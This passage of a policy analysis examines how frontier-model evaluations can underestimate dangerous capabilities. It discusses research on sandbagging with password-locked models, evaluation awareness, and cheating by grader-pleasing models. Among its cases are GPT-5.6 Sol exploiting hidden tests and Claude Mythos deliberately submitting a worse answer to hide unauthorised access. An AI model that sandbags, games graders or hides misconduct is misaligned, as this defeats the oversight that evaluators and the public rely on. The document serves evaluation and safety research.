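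The spread in scores for one fixed model therefore has no typical size. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 82 percentage points without any change to the weights. For gpt-oss, retraining by the same team raised one biology score from zero to above the expert baseline but changed the professional hacking score by no more than the margin of error. A developer who finds that extra effort adds nothing in one domain can therefore infer little about the others.

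## Test awareness, deliberate underperformance and cheating

More attempts, larger budgets and better tools raise a score only if the model tries its best. A model that fails on purpose will keep failing however many attempts it gets, and its scores will look the same as those of a model that has reached its limit. Google's cyber result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is flat in this way, since Deep Think did no better even with a large budget. There is no sign that the model was holding back, but a flat score can't rule that out.

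Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, makes a model look less capable than it is, while cheating usually makes it look more capable. Cheating, also called specification gaming or reward hacking, means reaching the goal in a way the testers did not intend. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that its task is a test, changes the score only if the model acts on it. A model can also cheat without considering whether the task is a test.

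Cheating and deliberate underperformance can also occur together. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It underperformed to hide the cheating rather than an ability.

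### Models trained to hide an ability

Testers who fail to find a hidden ability can't tell whether the model has one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by building models whose hidden abilities they knew. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so the researchers could measure how much of the hidden ability a method recovers without the password. In a hypothetical case where a locked model scores 20% without the password and 70% with it, a method that raises the score to 60% without the password has recovered 80% of the hidden ability.

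This early work used models of about seven billion parameters that did not reason before answering. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving a mathematics problem, fine-tuning on a single correct example often recovered most of the hidden ability. On multiple-choice questions, recovery took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model learns much less from one letter than from a full solution.

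The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. A locked model trained on examples from a weaker model outperformed the weaker one, but often stayed far below its own best however many examples it got. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for CBRN and cyber capabilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their own result weakens the conclusions from such a test.

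Testers who have no good examples can still use reinforcement learning if they can recognise a correct answer. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the locked model's ability to write and criticise code, provided its visible performance was good enough to start from. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that produced few correct solutions for the training to reward.

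Hofstätter and colleagues compared several elicitation methods on password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), including prompts with worked examples, training against refusals, and fine-tuning on correct answers. Fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective, according to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026).

Taylor, Black and colleagues at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether people could tell a sandbagging model from an honest one (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). One group trained five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a trigger such as a password. The other three were honest but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second group had 160 working hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified only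 one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, still worse than guessing.

Prompting failed largely because the sandbagging models had learned to imitate a real, weaker model, so their mistakes did not look deliberate.

Fine-tuning was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score after fine-tuning does not prove that a model was sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know what the model can do can still use fine-tuning without settling that question.

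The demonstrations need to come from a task on which the model is holding back. Taylor and colleagues found that examples from other tests had little effect. This fits the 2024 results, in which examples from one locked subject often unlocked others, even those with a different password, while examples from a subject that had not been locked did little.

Training against refusals was ineffective too. This matters for OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, because a model that no longer refuses may still be underperforming. But OpenAI also used reinforcement learning on the dangerous tasks, which raises the question of whether a model could resist that training.

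### Resistance to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. In one common method, the model attempts a task several times, and training favours the attempts that score above their average. If every attempt fails, the scores are all equal and training favours none of them.

Jang and colleagues trained reasoning models to avoid high-scoring actions on biosecurity or AI research tasks while performing normally on related ones. They then tried to recover the ability with reinforcement learning, simulating OpenAI's set-up for the biology tasks, but the models resisted the training. Greenblatt and colleagues had mostly succeeded with reinforcement learning in 2024, probably because the older models copied a weaker model, which sometimes gets things right, while the newer ones follow a strategy for underperforming.

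Fine-tuning the newer models on harmless examples quickly restored the ability, and it was not hard to catch these models with monitors that read their reasoning, or only their actions.

Adding small random changes to the weights also exposed these models. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) had tested this on a password-locked model, using questions about hazardous knowledge. The noise consistently raised the model's score across five repetitions. When the prompt contained the password, the same noise did not detectably improve the score. Noise should not improve a model that is already performing at its full ability, so a higher score after adding it is a warning sign.

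More recent methods work on a model's internal activity. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) compares that activity in about 40 pairs of honest and sandbagging runs and uses the difference to recover the sandbagged ability. The method is limited on models trained with "circuit breaking", which changes their internal representations as well as their answers.

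The method also needs honest runs for comparison, which a password-locked model produces when given the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that a tester who knows the password has no need for elicitation. The researchers instead wrote the beginning of the model's answer for it. This recovered part of the ability without any training, enough to stand in for honest behaviour.

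In nearly all of these experiments, the models underperformed because researchers had trained them to. Taylor and colleagues warn that it may be easier to restore full performance in such models than in one that chooses to sandbag without such training. A model that had to reason about its strategy might be easier to detect, or it might adapt to whatever the testers tried.

### Why stronger reasoning could make this likelier

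To underperform deliberately only when it matters, a model has to recognise a test and work out what a low score would achieve. Both should be easier for a model that reasons well. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an OpenAI training run. *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, also from Apollo Research, compares newer and older models on tests that include deliberate underperformance. Scheming here means covertly pursuing a goal that the developer or user doesn't share.

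Højmark and colleagues, also from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Two versions reasoned explicitly about the grader, the automated process that scores their work, in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to please it in 39% to 42%, in tests designed to bring out such behaviour. They must therefore have sometimes acted to please the grader without mentioning it, and counting explicit mentions will miss those cases.

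To test whether beliefs about the grader drive behaviour, the team trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, the other that it rewards honesty. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's beliefs about the grader therefore came to affect its behaviour more during training that was meant only to improve its capabilities.

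A model that seeks the grader's approval will normally try hard on a capability test, and may cheat, because graders usually reward high scores. But on a threshold test, a model that recognises that it is being tested for dangerous capabilities might infer that a low score would earn approval instead. Højmark and colleagues did not test whether models do this.

The evidence on cheating is better. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something unintended. In one, a model has to summarise several articles, but one is missing, and the model can pass a loose automatic check by inventing a summary of it. The paper compares four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of cheating rose in every pair, with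 relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

Reasoning effort mattered less than this training. All six models in that comparison cheated more overall at high effort than at low, but the difference was within the margin of error for three of them, and every model cheated less at high effort in at least one setting. Two Claude models cheated at least as much without reasoning as with it. Sun and colleagues found a far stronger effect in the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, which looked up reference solutions almost five times as often at extra-high effort as at low effort. Comparing a model with its reasoning mode on and off may reveal some of the cheating, but it will miss any that training causes in both settings.

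A percentage for evaluation awareness also depends on how researchers measure it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) applied six approaches to open models and found that their behavior in tests, their internal activity and their reactions to safety-related framing were only weakly correlated. The rise to 20.6% therefore describes that training run and doesn't predict how another model would score on a different measure.

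Awareness also does not always change behaviour in the same way. According to *models may behave worse when eval aware*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Gemini avoided unethical actions when it reasoned that a scenario was a trap. When it reasoned that the scenario was a safety test, it took fewer unethical actions than usual but still took some. These results concern conduct, and a model could behave better in a test without hiding any of its abilities.

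Gemini 4 Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, and it is unclear how much this affects its results. Google DeepMind's CBRN assessment of Argon has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, but its cyber and manipulation assessments do not. Hacking challenges with a hidden flag are surely among the easiest tests to recognise, so the question deserves as much attention in the cyber assessment.

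### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In METR's usual set-up, Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested. In some runs, it obtained information about hidden tests or found source code that revealed the expected answer.

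| How METR scored cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The rule for scoring cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, even when the runs are the same. Suppose that in 100 runs at tasks of a certain length, a model succeeds honestly in 40, fails honestly in 20 and cheats in 40. Its success rate is 40% if testers count cheating as failure, 67% if they leave those runs out, and 80% if they count cheating as success. These tasks are therefore beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

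Each rule depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that it could never have solved those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it always could. Excluding them assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. For Sol, excluding the attempts also left several of the long tasks without any data, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

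METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test of the model did little to support it.

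Whether a shortcut should count depends on which capability the threshold covers. Finding a flaw in a test environment is weak evidence that a model can do research, but it is close to the skill a hacking test is meant to measure. If Google had not counted the two hard hacking challenges that Gemini 3 Pro solved by a shortcut, its score might have been nine out of twelve instead of eleven.

Clearer instructions can reduce cheating. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues explicitly told models not to use the exploit available in each setting, cheating fell for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had started at a low rate. Some cheating remained, and testers can only forbid exploits they know about.

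### How far "below the threshold" still holds

One reason for serious doubt is that specialists in the auditing game, despite having plenty of time, could not tell sandbagging models from honest ones. METR took some comfort from the fact that Sol's misconduct was fairly open, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. But METR says it could become more worried if later models showed much less misconduct, since they might have learned to avoid detection. If these doubts are right, a low score is weak evidence of low capability until the developer can show that the model was doing its best.

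However, nobody has shown a current model consistently hiding a dangerous capability from its developer without training or instructions to do so. Taylor and colleagues think today's models would probably not get past basic monitoring. Jang and colleagues found that frontier models can reason about holding back during training if they know enough about their situation, but seldom act on that reasoning. METR considers limited capability a more important barrier to a catastrophic loss of control than good alignment, at least for current models.

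The second view better fits the evidence on the models developers have assessed so far. If Google underestimated Gemini 3.1 Pro, a poor scaffold or too few attempts is a more likely reason than sandbagging. Cheating is already distorting published measurements, but if testers count it as success, it raises scores, so a score that still falls below the threshold is, if anything, more convincing.

Sandbagging will be hardest to rule out where people can't show the model how to do better. Designers of a hacking challenge know the solution, and biologists can write a correct protocol, so testers in those fields can fine-tune a model on good examples and see whether its score jumps. On RE-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro already beat the human reference solutions on average, so fine-tuning it on human-level examples could leave it well short of its real ability, as weak examples did in 2024. The alternative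 is reinforcement learning, which Jang and colleagues' models resisted.

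## How much elicitation a "below the threshold" claim needs

When a developer reports that a model is below a threshold, it has seen the model fail certain tests and concludes that attackers could not use it to cause severe harm. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The tests cover the threat, so a model able to cause the harm would do well on them.
2. The testers got as much out of the model as the relevant actors could.
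3. The model fell short of the threshold by a clear margin.
4. The margin will last until the next test.

If a reader is 90% sure of each of the four premises, and their doubts are independent, they should be only about 66% sure that all four hold. If any premise is false, the model may still be below the threshold, but the test does not show that it is.

When a test has a numerical score, the last three premises fit into one inequality. Let *s* be the measured score, *e* the points a relevant actor could add through better elicitation, *g* the points that progress adds each month, and *t* the number of months until the next test. If a model reaches the capability level at a score of *T*, the claim holds as long as

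$$s + e + g\,t < T.$$

Suppose the level (*T*) is 60 points, the model scored 30 (*s*), better elicitation could add 15 (*e*), and progress adds two points a month (all illustrative figures). The total is 57 after six months and 61 after eight, so the result supports a "below the threshold" claim for six months but not for eight. Real scores don't rise in a straight line, and nobody knows exactly how much better elicitation could add. For RE-Bench, Google has published the model's score but not the level, so outsiders can't do even this rough calculation.

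### How the premises can fail

Many tests measure an ability that an attacker would need but that isn't enough for an attack. Google DeepMind describes its multiple-choice biology questions this way. A model that fails them probably can't help much with a weapon, so a low score supports a "below" verdict. A high score doesn't establish that the model is above the threshold, because the user may still be unable to do the laboratory work. RE-Bench has the same limitation, since it covers only a narrow part of AI research. Once models pass such a test, the developer needs a harder one, as Google did when Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven of its twelve hard hacking challenges.

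The threat can also change after the developer builds the test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says clear cyber thresholds are inherently difficult to set because new vulnerabilities keep appearing while defenders patch old ones. A set of challenges based on past attacks may therefore miss attacks that a new model makes practical.

A weakly elicited model can seem to lack abilities it has. METR's 2024 guidelines on elicitation distinguish real failures from spurious ones, such as refusals or formatting errors, that a little more work could remove. When Gemini 3 Pro produced a malformed command in Google's tests, the harness returned the error to the model and allowed up to five tries. Google DeepMind also searched samples of the transcripts for faults, and in the agentic tests it used an automated check for twelve kinds of failure.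 It checked for sandbagging in every domain and found none.

These precautions catch accidents, but they can't reveal a better scaffold that nobody on the team thought of. They also protect poorly against a model that hides its ability well, since people reading transcripts mostly failed to identify the sandbagging models in AISI's auditing game. Google's description of its cyber tests includes prompts, tools, retries and repeated attempts, but not extra training of the model.

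When Google decides whether a model may have reached a CCL, it includes a safety margin for the limits of its threat models and tests. It has not given a figure for this margin, and the size is hard to judge from what it publishes. In November 2025, it called Gemini 3 Pro's average of 1.04 on RE-Bench "substantially below" the alert threshold. Three months later, it called 1.27 simply "below".

A margin can also shrink without any change to the model, as users find better prompts and build better tools.

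### What a run of failures can rule out

Gemini 3 Pro completed none of Google's 13 simulated attacks. Suppose those 13 are a random sample of the attacks that matter, and that under the same test conditions the model could complete a share *q* of all such attacks. It would fail all 13 with probability (1 − *q*)^13. At 95% confidence, the highest value of *q* still compatible with the result is the one that makes this probability 5%:

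$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 21\%.$$

The result therefore fits both a model that can't complete any such attack and one that can complete a fifth of them. Google would need 59 challenges with no successes to lower the limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

However, Google and its partner built the 13 challenges to cover seven attack patterns, so they are not a random sample. Each pattern has fewer than two challenges on average. Two failures on one pattern are compatible with a solve rate of up to 78% for that pattern, so the test could easily miss a model that is good at only one kind of attack. The challenges may also be easier than real attacks, because a simulated network may lack alert security staff, or harder, because a real attacker can look for the weakest of many targets.

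The number of attempts is a separate source of error. If a model has a 0.5% chance of solving a task on each attempt, there is a 78% chance that 50 attempts will all fail, but a 92% chance that at least one of 500 will succeed. The table shows what evaluators can conclude when every attempt at a single task fails.

| Failed attempts | Chance of missing a task with 0.5% success per attempt | Highest success rate per attempt still compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
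|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 25.9% |
| 50 | 78% | 5.8% |
| 75 | 69% | 3.9% |
| 200 | 37% | 1.5% |
| 500 | 8% | 0.6% |

Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each of the older challenges. If it also gave the model 75 attempts at each of the 13 new ones, the model failed all 975, which limits its average success rate to about 0.3% per attempt. A model with this rate on every challenge could still score 0 out of 13 in Google's test, but an attacker who used it to make 500 attempts at each challenge would solve about ten. This is the extreme case that the data allow, and the true rate may well be zero.

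These calculations assume that attempts are independent. If the model fails because it lacks a tool, it will fail on all 500 attempts, and the extra attempts only make the result look more reliable.

Testers can often measure rare successes without so much repetition. Suppose an attack has four stages, and the model gets through them 30%, 25%, 30% and 22% of the time. It completes the whole attack in about 0.5% of attempts, so 500 full attempts would produce only two or three successes. The testers could instead complete the earlier stages for the model and start it 50 times at each stage. Those 200 shorter attempts would produce 11 to 15 successes per stage on average, enough for a rough estimate of the overall rate. The method assumes that the model does as well from a prepared starting point as it would if it had reached that point by itself.

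The effort required also depends on how the threshold defines success. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template policy for an imaginary developer, has a cyber level for models that can solve challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, with 50% reliability. A model with a 50% success rate on a task would fail five times in a row only 3% of the time, so a few attempts per task are enough. Google's cyber CCL concerns added expected harm and sets no success rate, so even rare successes may count.

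### When to stop testing

One stopping rule is to match the resources of a named adversary. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* quotes a critic who proposed a rule of this kind, testing how well a model could do with $1,000 of inference and a really good scaffold. The critic argued that most companies wrote their safety frameworks around 2023, before extra inference compute made such a difference. The critic added that if developers had already tested models this way, releasing Deep Think would probably not have changed the safety picture much.

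But $1,000 is a small budget for a long cyber task. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) lists the model's introductory price as $10 per million output tokens. At that price, $1,000 buys 100 million output tokens, about as many tokens as AISI allowed for one run of its simulated network attack. Claude Mythos Preview completed that attack in three of ten runs, so a tester who could afford only one run would have had a 70% chance of seeing it fail.

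The number of adversaries matters as well as the resources each one has. If 100 groups each make 50 attempts at a task with a 0.5% success rate, about 22 of them will succeed at least once. A threshold based on expected harm has to account for all the groups, but a threshold based on a single actor's capability does not. Attackers may also have many months to experiment with a released model, while the developer has to reach a verdict before release.

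Alternatively, testers can continue until the gains level off, so they don't have to guess who the attackers are. This works reasonably well when a score rises gradually, but not when success is rare. On the 0.5% task, the score will stay at zero through the first 50 attempts 78% of the time, and a tester following this rule would stop there. A plateau also doesn't show whether methods the testers never tried, such as letting the model submit more than one answer, would raise the score.

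Testers can also work to an agreed standard of effort and add a fixed margin for later improvement. They might treat a model as if it had scored 15 points higher, or as if it had been trained with five times the computation. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, so that margin would often be too small. A fixed margin is easy to apply and check, but no single figure suits every domain, as the uneven results of retraining gpt-oss showed.

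Testers need more than one rule for deciding how much elicitation is enough. They should put in at least as much effort as the adversary's resources would allow. If the score is still rising at that point, they should continue, because they may have underestimated the adversary. They should then add a margin for what the model might gain after the test. If successes are rare, the minimum effort must include enough attempts to detect them, whether or not the score is still rising.

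### What company frameworks and the EU Code require

In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind commits to "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations". "Seek to" makes this an aim rather than a guarantee, and "appropriate" lets Google decide the amount. The framework sets no minimum for attempts, tokens or spending.

Google concedes that others may put in far more effort than it does, so it calls for "conservatism" in evaluations, but it doesn't say how much. It makes an exception for AI research because it doesn't expect any other group to put much more effort into that work, so it may use its own research progress as evidence alongside tests.

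The exception is reasonable for the acceleration level, which depends on whether a model "has been used" to speed up AI development, because Google can observe that. But staff need time to learn what a new model can do, so early experience may understate its eventual effect. Google makes no such exception for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and there its own concession is a reason to put a large margin between the test result and the CCL.

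The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a more specific standard. Its tests were meant to approximate everything the adversary in the threat model could elicit from the AI model. Testers were to use the highest-capability settings, the best scaffolds, and a version of the model that almost never refused for safety reasons. OpenAI treated the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

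An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, also based its testing requirements on what attackers could do. To show that a model was below a threshold, Anthropic's researchers had to try to get useful results from it with enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers. They had to assume that attackers might get around the safeguards or steal the weights, so they tested models without safety training that could hide an ability. They also considered what scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting could add, and informally forecast how much results would improve before the next round of tests. Such forecasts are one of the few requirements that directly address whether a model's margin below the threshold will last.

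The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, requires state-of-the-art elicitation. Under its safety and security chapter, developers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in each risk scenario, and the tools and scaffolds that the developers expect people to use. They must also minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving them during tests. For Google, this is stricter than "appropriate" effort.

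METR based its template mainly on the Code. The imaginary developer commits to state-of-the-art elicitation "to avoid underestimating model capabilities" and to safety margins. It runs lighter tests each time effective compute doubles and repeats the full assessment of its most capable model on the market at least every six months. It can skip the repeat if the model and the ways it can be used haven't changed, if a more capable model will be on the market within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". METR does not present the template as an ideal policy and doubts that following it would reduce risks to an acceptable level.

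A "state-of-the-art" standard rises as elicitation methods improve, unlike a fixed number of attempts. It also leaves more room for argument, because the best methods may be unpublished and testers can disagree about which one suits a task. Requiring state-of-the-art methods along with a published minimum for attempts and budget would be easier to check.

### The objection from proof and cost

Developers can always try another prompt, another scaffold or another thousand attempts. If "below the threshold" means that nobody could ever get a better result, no developer could establish it, and testing would have no natural end. Money spent on more testing also could not be spent on safeguards.

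A threshold decision requires good evidence that the model's success rate is too low to matter for the actors in question. A limited number of tests can provide this evidence if the tasks and set-up are right, although no number of failures can show that the rate is exactly zero.

The cost depends mostly on the length of the runs. Giving Argon 500 attempts at each of 13 challenges would take 6,500 runs. At the introductory price that Help Net Security reports, the output would cost $65,000 if each run produced a million tokens, and $6.5 million if each produced 100 million. The price will double after the introductory period. Google can presumably afford even the larger sum for a leading model, though perhaps not for every version. Testing stage by stage would reduce the cost considerably.

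Basing the limit on elicitation on the adversary's resources answers much of the objection when a level concerns actors with modest means. If nobody in the relevant group could spend $100,000 on a biological attack plan, testers don't need to simulate someone who could. This answers less of the objection for state-backed hackers, who may have a larger budget than the testers, and for stolen weights, which the thief can retrain.

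A developer can also report that it cannot rule out that the model has reached the level. Google DeepMind provides for this verdict and commits to applying mitigations when it gives it. The developer then acts without waiting for proof of a dangerous capability, and it has an incentive to test better because it must otherwise accept stronger safeguards. But the verdict covers both a model close to the level and a model that the developer hardly tested. To be informative, it should come with the test results and an explanation of what remains uncertain.

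A developer can also assume that the model is dangerous and rely on safeguards. Google's framework allows a limited version of this. Google DeepMind may skip the full capability assessment when it releases a model to a small number of trusted testers, provided its governance body would accept the remaining risk even if the model had reached the capability level. For a large public release, the safeguards must do much more. Google DeepMind's report on Argon has separate sections on how much misuse the safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them.

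Relying on safeguards doesn't remove the problem of elicitation. A failure to find a jailbreak, like a failure to get a model through a hacking challenge, is reassuring only if the team tried at least as hard as an attacker would. Safeguards that run on Google's servers also give no protection once someone has stolen the weights. Developers who rely on safeguards therefore still need to test their models before applying mitigations, as *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends.

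The objection is therefore a good reason to drop unlimited claims such as "this model cannot help attackers", but not to test less. A developer can instead state which actors it considered, how much effort it put into eliciting what they could, and how long it expects the result to hold.

### The safety buffer between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

Google's safety buffer relies on the assumption that its models will not go from below the alert threshold to the CCL between two regular rounds of tests. Results for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) and Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) test that assumption over eleven months. Google DeepMind kept the November wording of the CBRN and cyber CCLs in its April 2026 framework, so a change of definition can't explain the change in these verdicts.

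The assumption barely held in biology. In the summary that Mowshowitz quotes, Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the CCL, but did not report that the model had reached it. But no leading model had triggered the alert since November, so Google never got the early warning the alert threshold is supposed to give.

Progress was slower in cyber. Google's models had reached the alert threshold by August 2025 at the latest, and at least fourteen months passed before Google reported that one might be approaching the CCL. If the February verdict was right, the model line covered most of the distance between those two thresholds in biology in under eight months. The time it takes to get from the alert threshold to the CCL can therefore vary widely.

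The third test is the stealth and situational awareness level, a tracked level that Google DeepMind defines in almost the same words as the lower of the two critical levels for misalignment in the November report. The only difference is that the model must be able to "discover" relevant details of its deployment setting, rather than "work out" those details as in November. Under the November labels, misalignment, like biology, would therefore have gone from below the alert threshold to possibly approaching a critical level in under eight months.

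Such fast changes may mean that Argon was a large step forward, as Google describes it. Or the February tests may have underestimated Gemini 3.1 Pro, in which case the models passed the alert threshold earlier and progress was slower than it looks. Google could check by running Argon's tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same scaffolds and budgets. If the older model scored much better than it had in February, weak elicitation would explain part of the change.

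More frequent tests would have helped only if they covered the leading models and not just the Flash line. Under the six-month rule in METR's template, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have been due for another full assessment in August, unless an exception applied. That assessment would have shown how much the model already on the market had gained from better tools and prompts, though it would not have measured Argon. Google ties its full assessments to new frontier models and large improvements, so a better scaffold built by someone else does not automatically trigger a new test.

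Google's glossary describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the CCLs. For biology and stealth, that margin is too small if the leading model goes almost eight months between full assessments and then improves this much in one step. The results from February to October give Google a strong reason to test more often and lower its alert thresholds.

The buffer offers little protection for the next leading model in biology or cyber. Google will have to show that the model is below the CCL itself or rely on safeguards. Help Net Security reported that Google was strengthening its protections against cyber and CBRN misuse before releasing Argon broadly.

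## Checking a reported result from published documents and public access

An outsider with no access to Google's staff, private tests or unreleased models can still check a finding such as "below the alert threshold". They can read what Google published and ask whether the results support the conclusion, or rerun some of the tests on the public version of the model. Reading takes little effort and shows what is missing from a report. Rerunning tests sometimes reveals that a published score is wrong, which reading seldom does.

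### What a report has to state

A reader can start with the three questions in *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. What exactly is the developer claiming, what did it test, and do the two match? Google claims that Gemini 3.1 Pro can't replace a whole machine-learning research team, and it tested the model on a few engineering tasks. The claim and the test match only if a model able to replace a team would score well above 1.27 on those tasks, and a reader can't judge that without knowing what score Google would have found alarming.

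The table lists what readers need to know to check a threshold claim. It compares Google DeepMind's February card on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the November report on Gemini 3 Pro, which the card refers readers to for details.

| What readers need | Gemini 3.1 Pro card (February 2026) | Gemini 3 Pro report (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Model version tested | Name only | Final version for cyber, manipulation and AI research; "similar earlier version" for misalignment and most CBRN tests |
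| Mode and effort level | Deep Think on or off; no effort level | Not stated |
| Budget per attempt | "High levels of inference", no figure | Two hours on RE-Bench; no token limits |
| Number of attempts | Not stated | 75 in cyber, 16 on RE-Bench, 50 in misalignment |
| Scaffold and tools | Not stated | Described |
| Safeguards on or off | Not stated | Not stated for Google's own tests |
| Value of the alert threshold | Not stated | Not stated |
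| Comparison point | Human solution on RE-Bench, flashcards for manipulation, Gemini 3 Pro | Similar, plus a web-search baseline for CBRN |
| Uncertainty | Not stated | 95% confidence intervals on RE-Bench |

If Google used its November methods again in February, the right-hand column fills many of the gaps in the middle one. It can't include Deep Think's inference budget, because Google tested Deep Think three months after publishing the November report. Neither document gives the numerical alert threshold.

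Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the web version of the card, shows that the company can be more precise. Its table of general benchmarks gives the thinking level of every model, names the harness for one coding test and marks two others as single attempts. The only such detail in the safety table on the same page is whether Deep Think was on.

Google may have good reasons to keep an alert threshold private. A future model could learn the number from its training data and deliberately score just below it, and Google may not want to tie a judgment based on many kinds of evidence to a single score. Neither is a reason to keep Deep Think's budget private.

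A close reader can also find small inconsistencies and omissions. In its November report, Google DeepMind refers to five stealth challenges in one passage and four in another, and gives the result as one out of four. This may be a mistake, or Google may have dropped a challenge. Google also gives the step limit for older models in the cyber tests (40), but not the higher limit for Gemini 3 Pro.

### The STREAM standard

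*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline, and the interpretation of the results. The team consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

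Each criterion has a minimum version, worth half a point, and a full version, worth one point. For elicitation, developers meet the minimum by listing their methods for each test, including prompts, tools and scaffold. For full credit, they also have to state the limit on time or tokens, so Google's phrase "high levels of inference" would not be enough.

The team wrote a sample passage showing how a developer could publish a threshold for an imaginary test of laboratory troubleshooting. In the passage, the developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skills. A higher score would lead to more testing. It would be only minor evidence that the model has those skills, because the questions are multiple choice. Readers of such a report know what each result would mean before seeing the score.

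If a detail could help an attacker, the developer can give it to an independent party, such as a government institute, and publish that party's confirmation. As McCaslin and colleagues stress, STREAM measures the quality of reporting and not the safety of the model, so a developer could get full marks for honestly reporting a bad test.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, at least one developer had met the minimum for at least one test. Each developer's best-reported test met fewer criteria, even counting those it met only partially: 5 of 19 applicable criteria for Google, 11 of 20 for OpenAI and 11 of 23 for Anthropic.

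No developer met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, full elicitation details, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed its conclusion. The last two are also the main gaps in Google's February card.

The three researchers had all helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some items differently. Before finalising their assessments, they sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections. They examined only three reports, all from before the standard existed, and had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

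A reported score can be misleading if the test format is left out. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggested no progress, but it had used an easier format with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio, which developed the test, had the models pick out all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Google found no significant change on the same test for Gemini 3 Pro in November. If it used the easier format, it could have missed an improvement in the same way.

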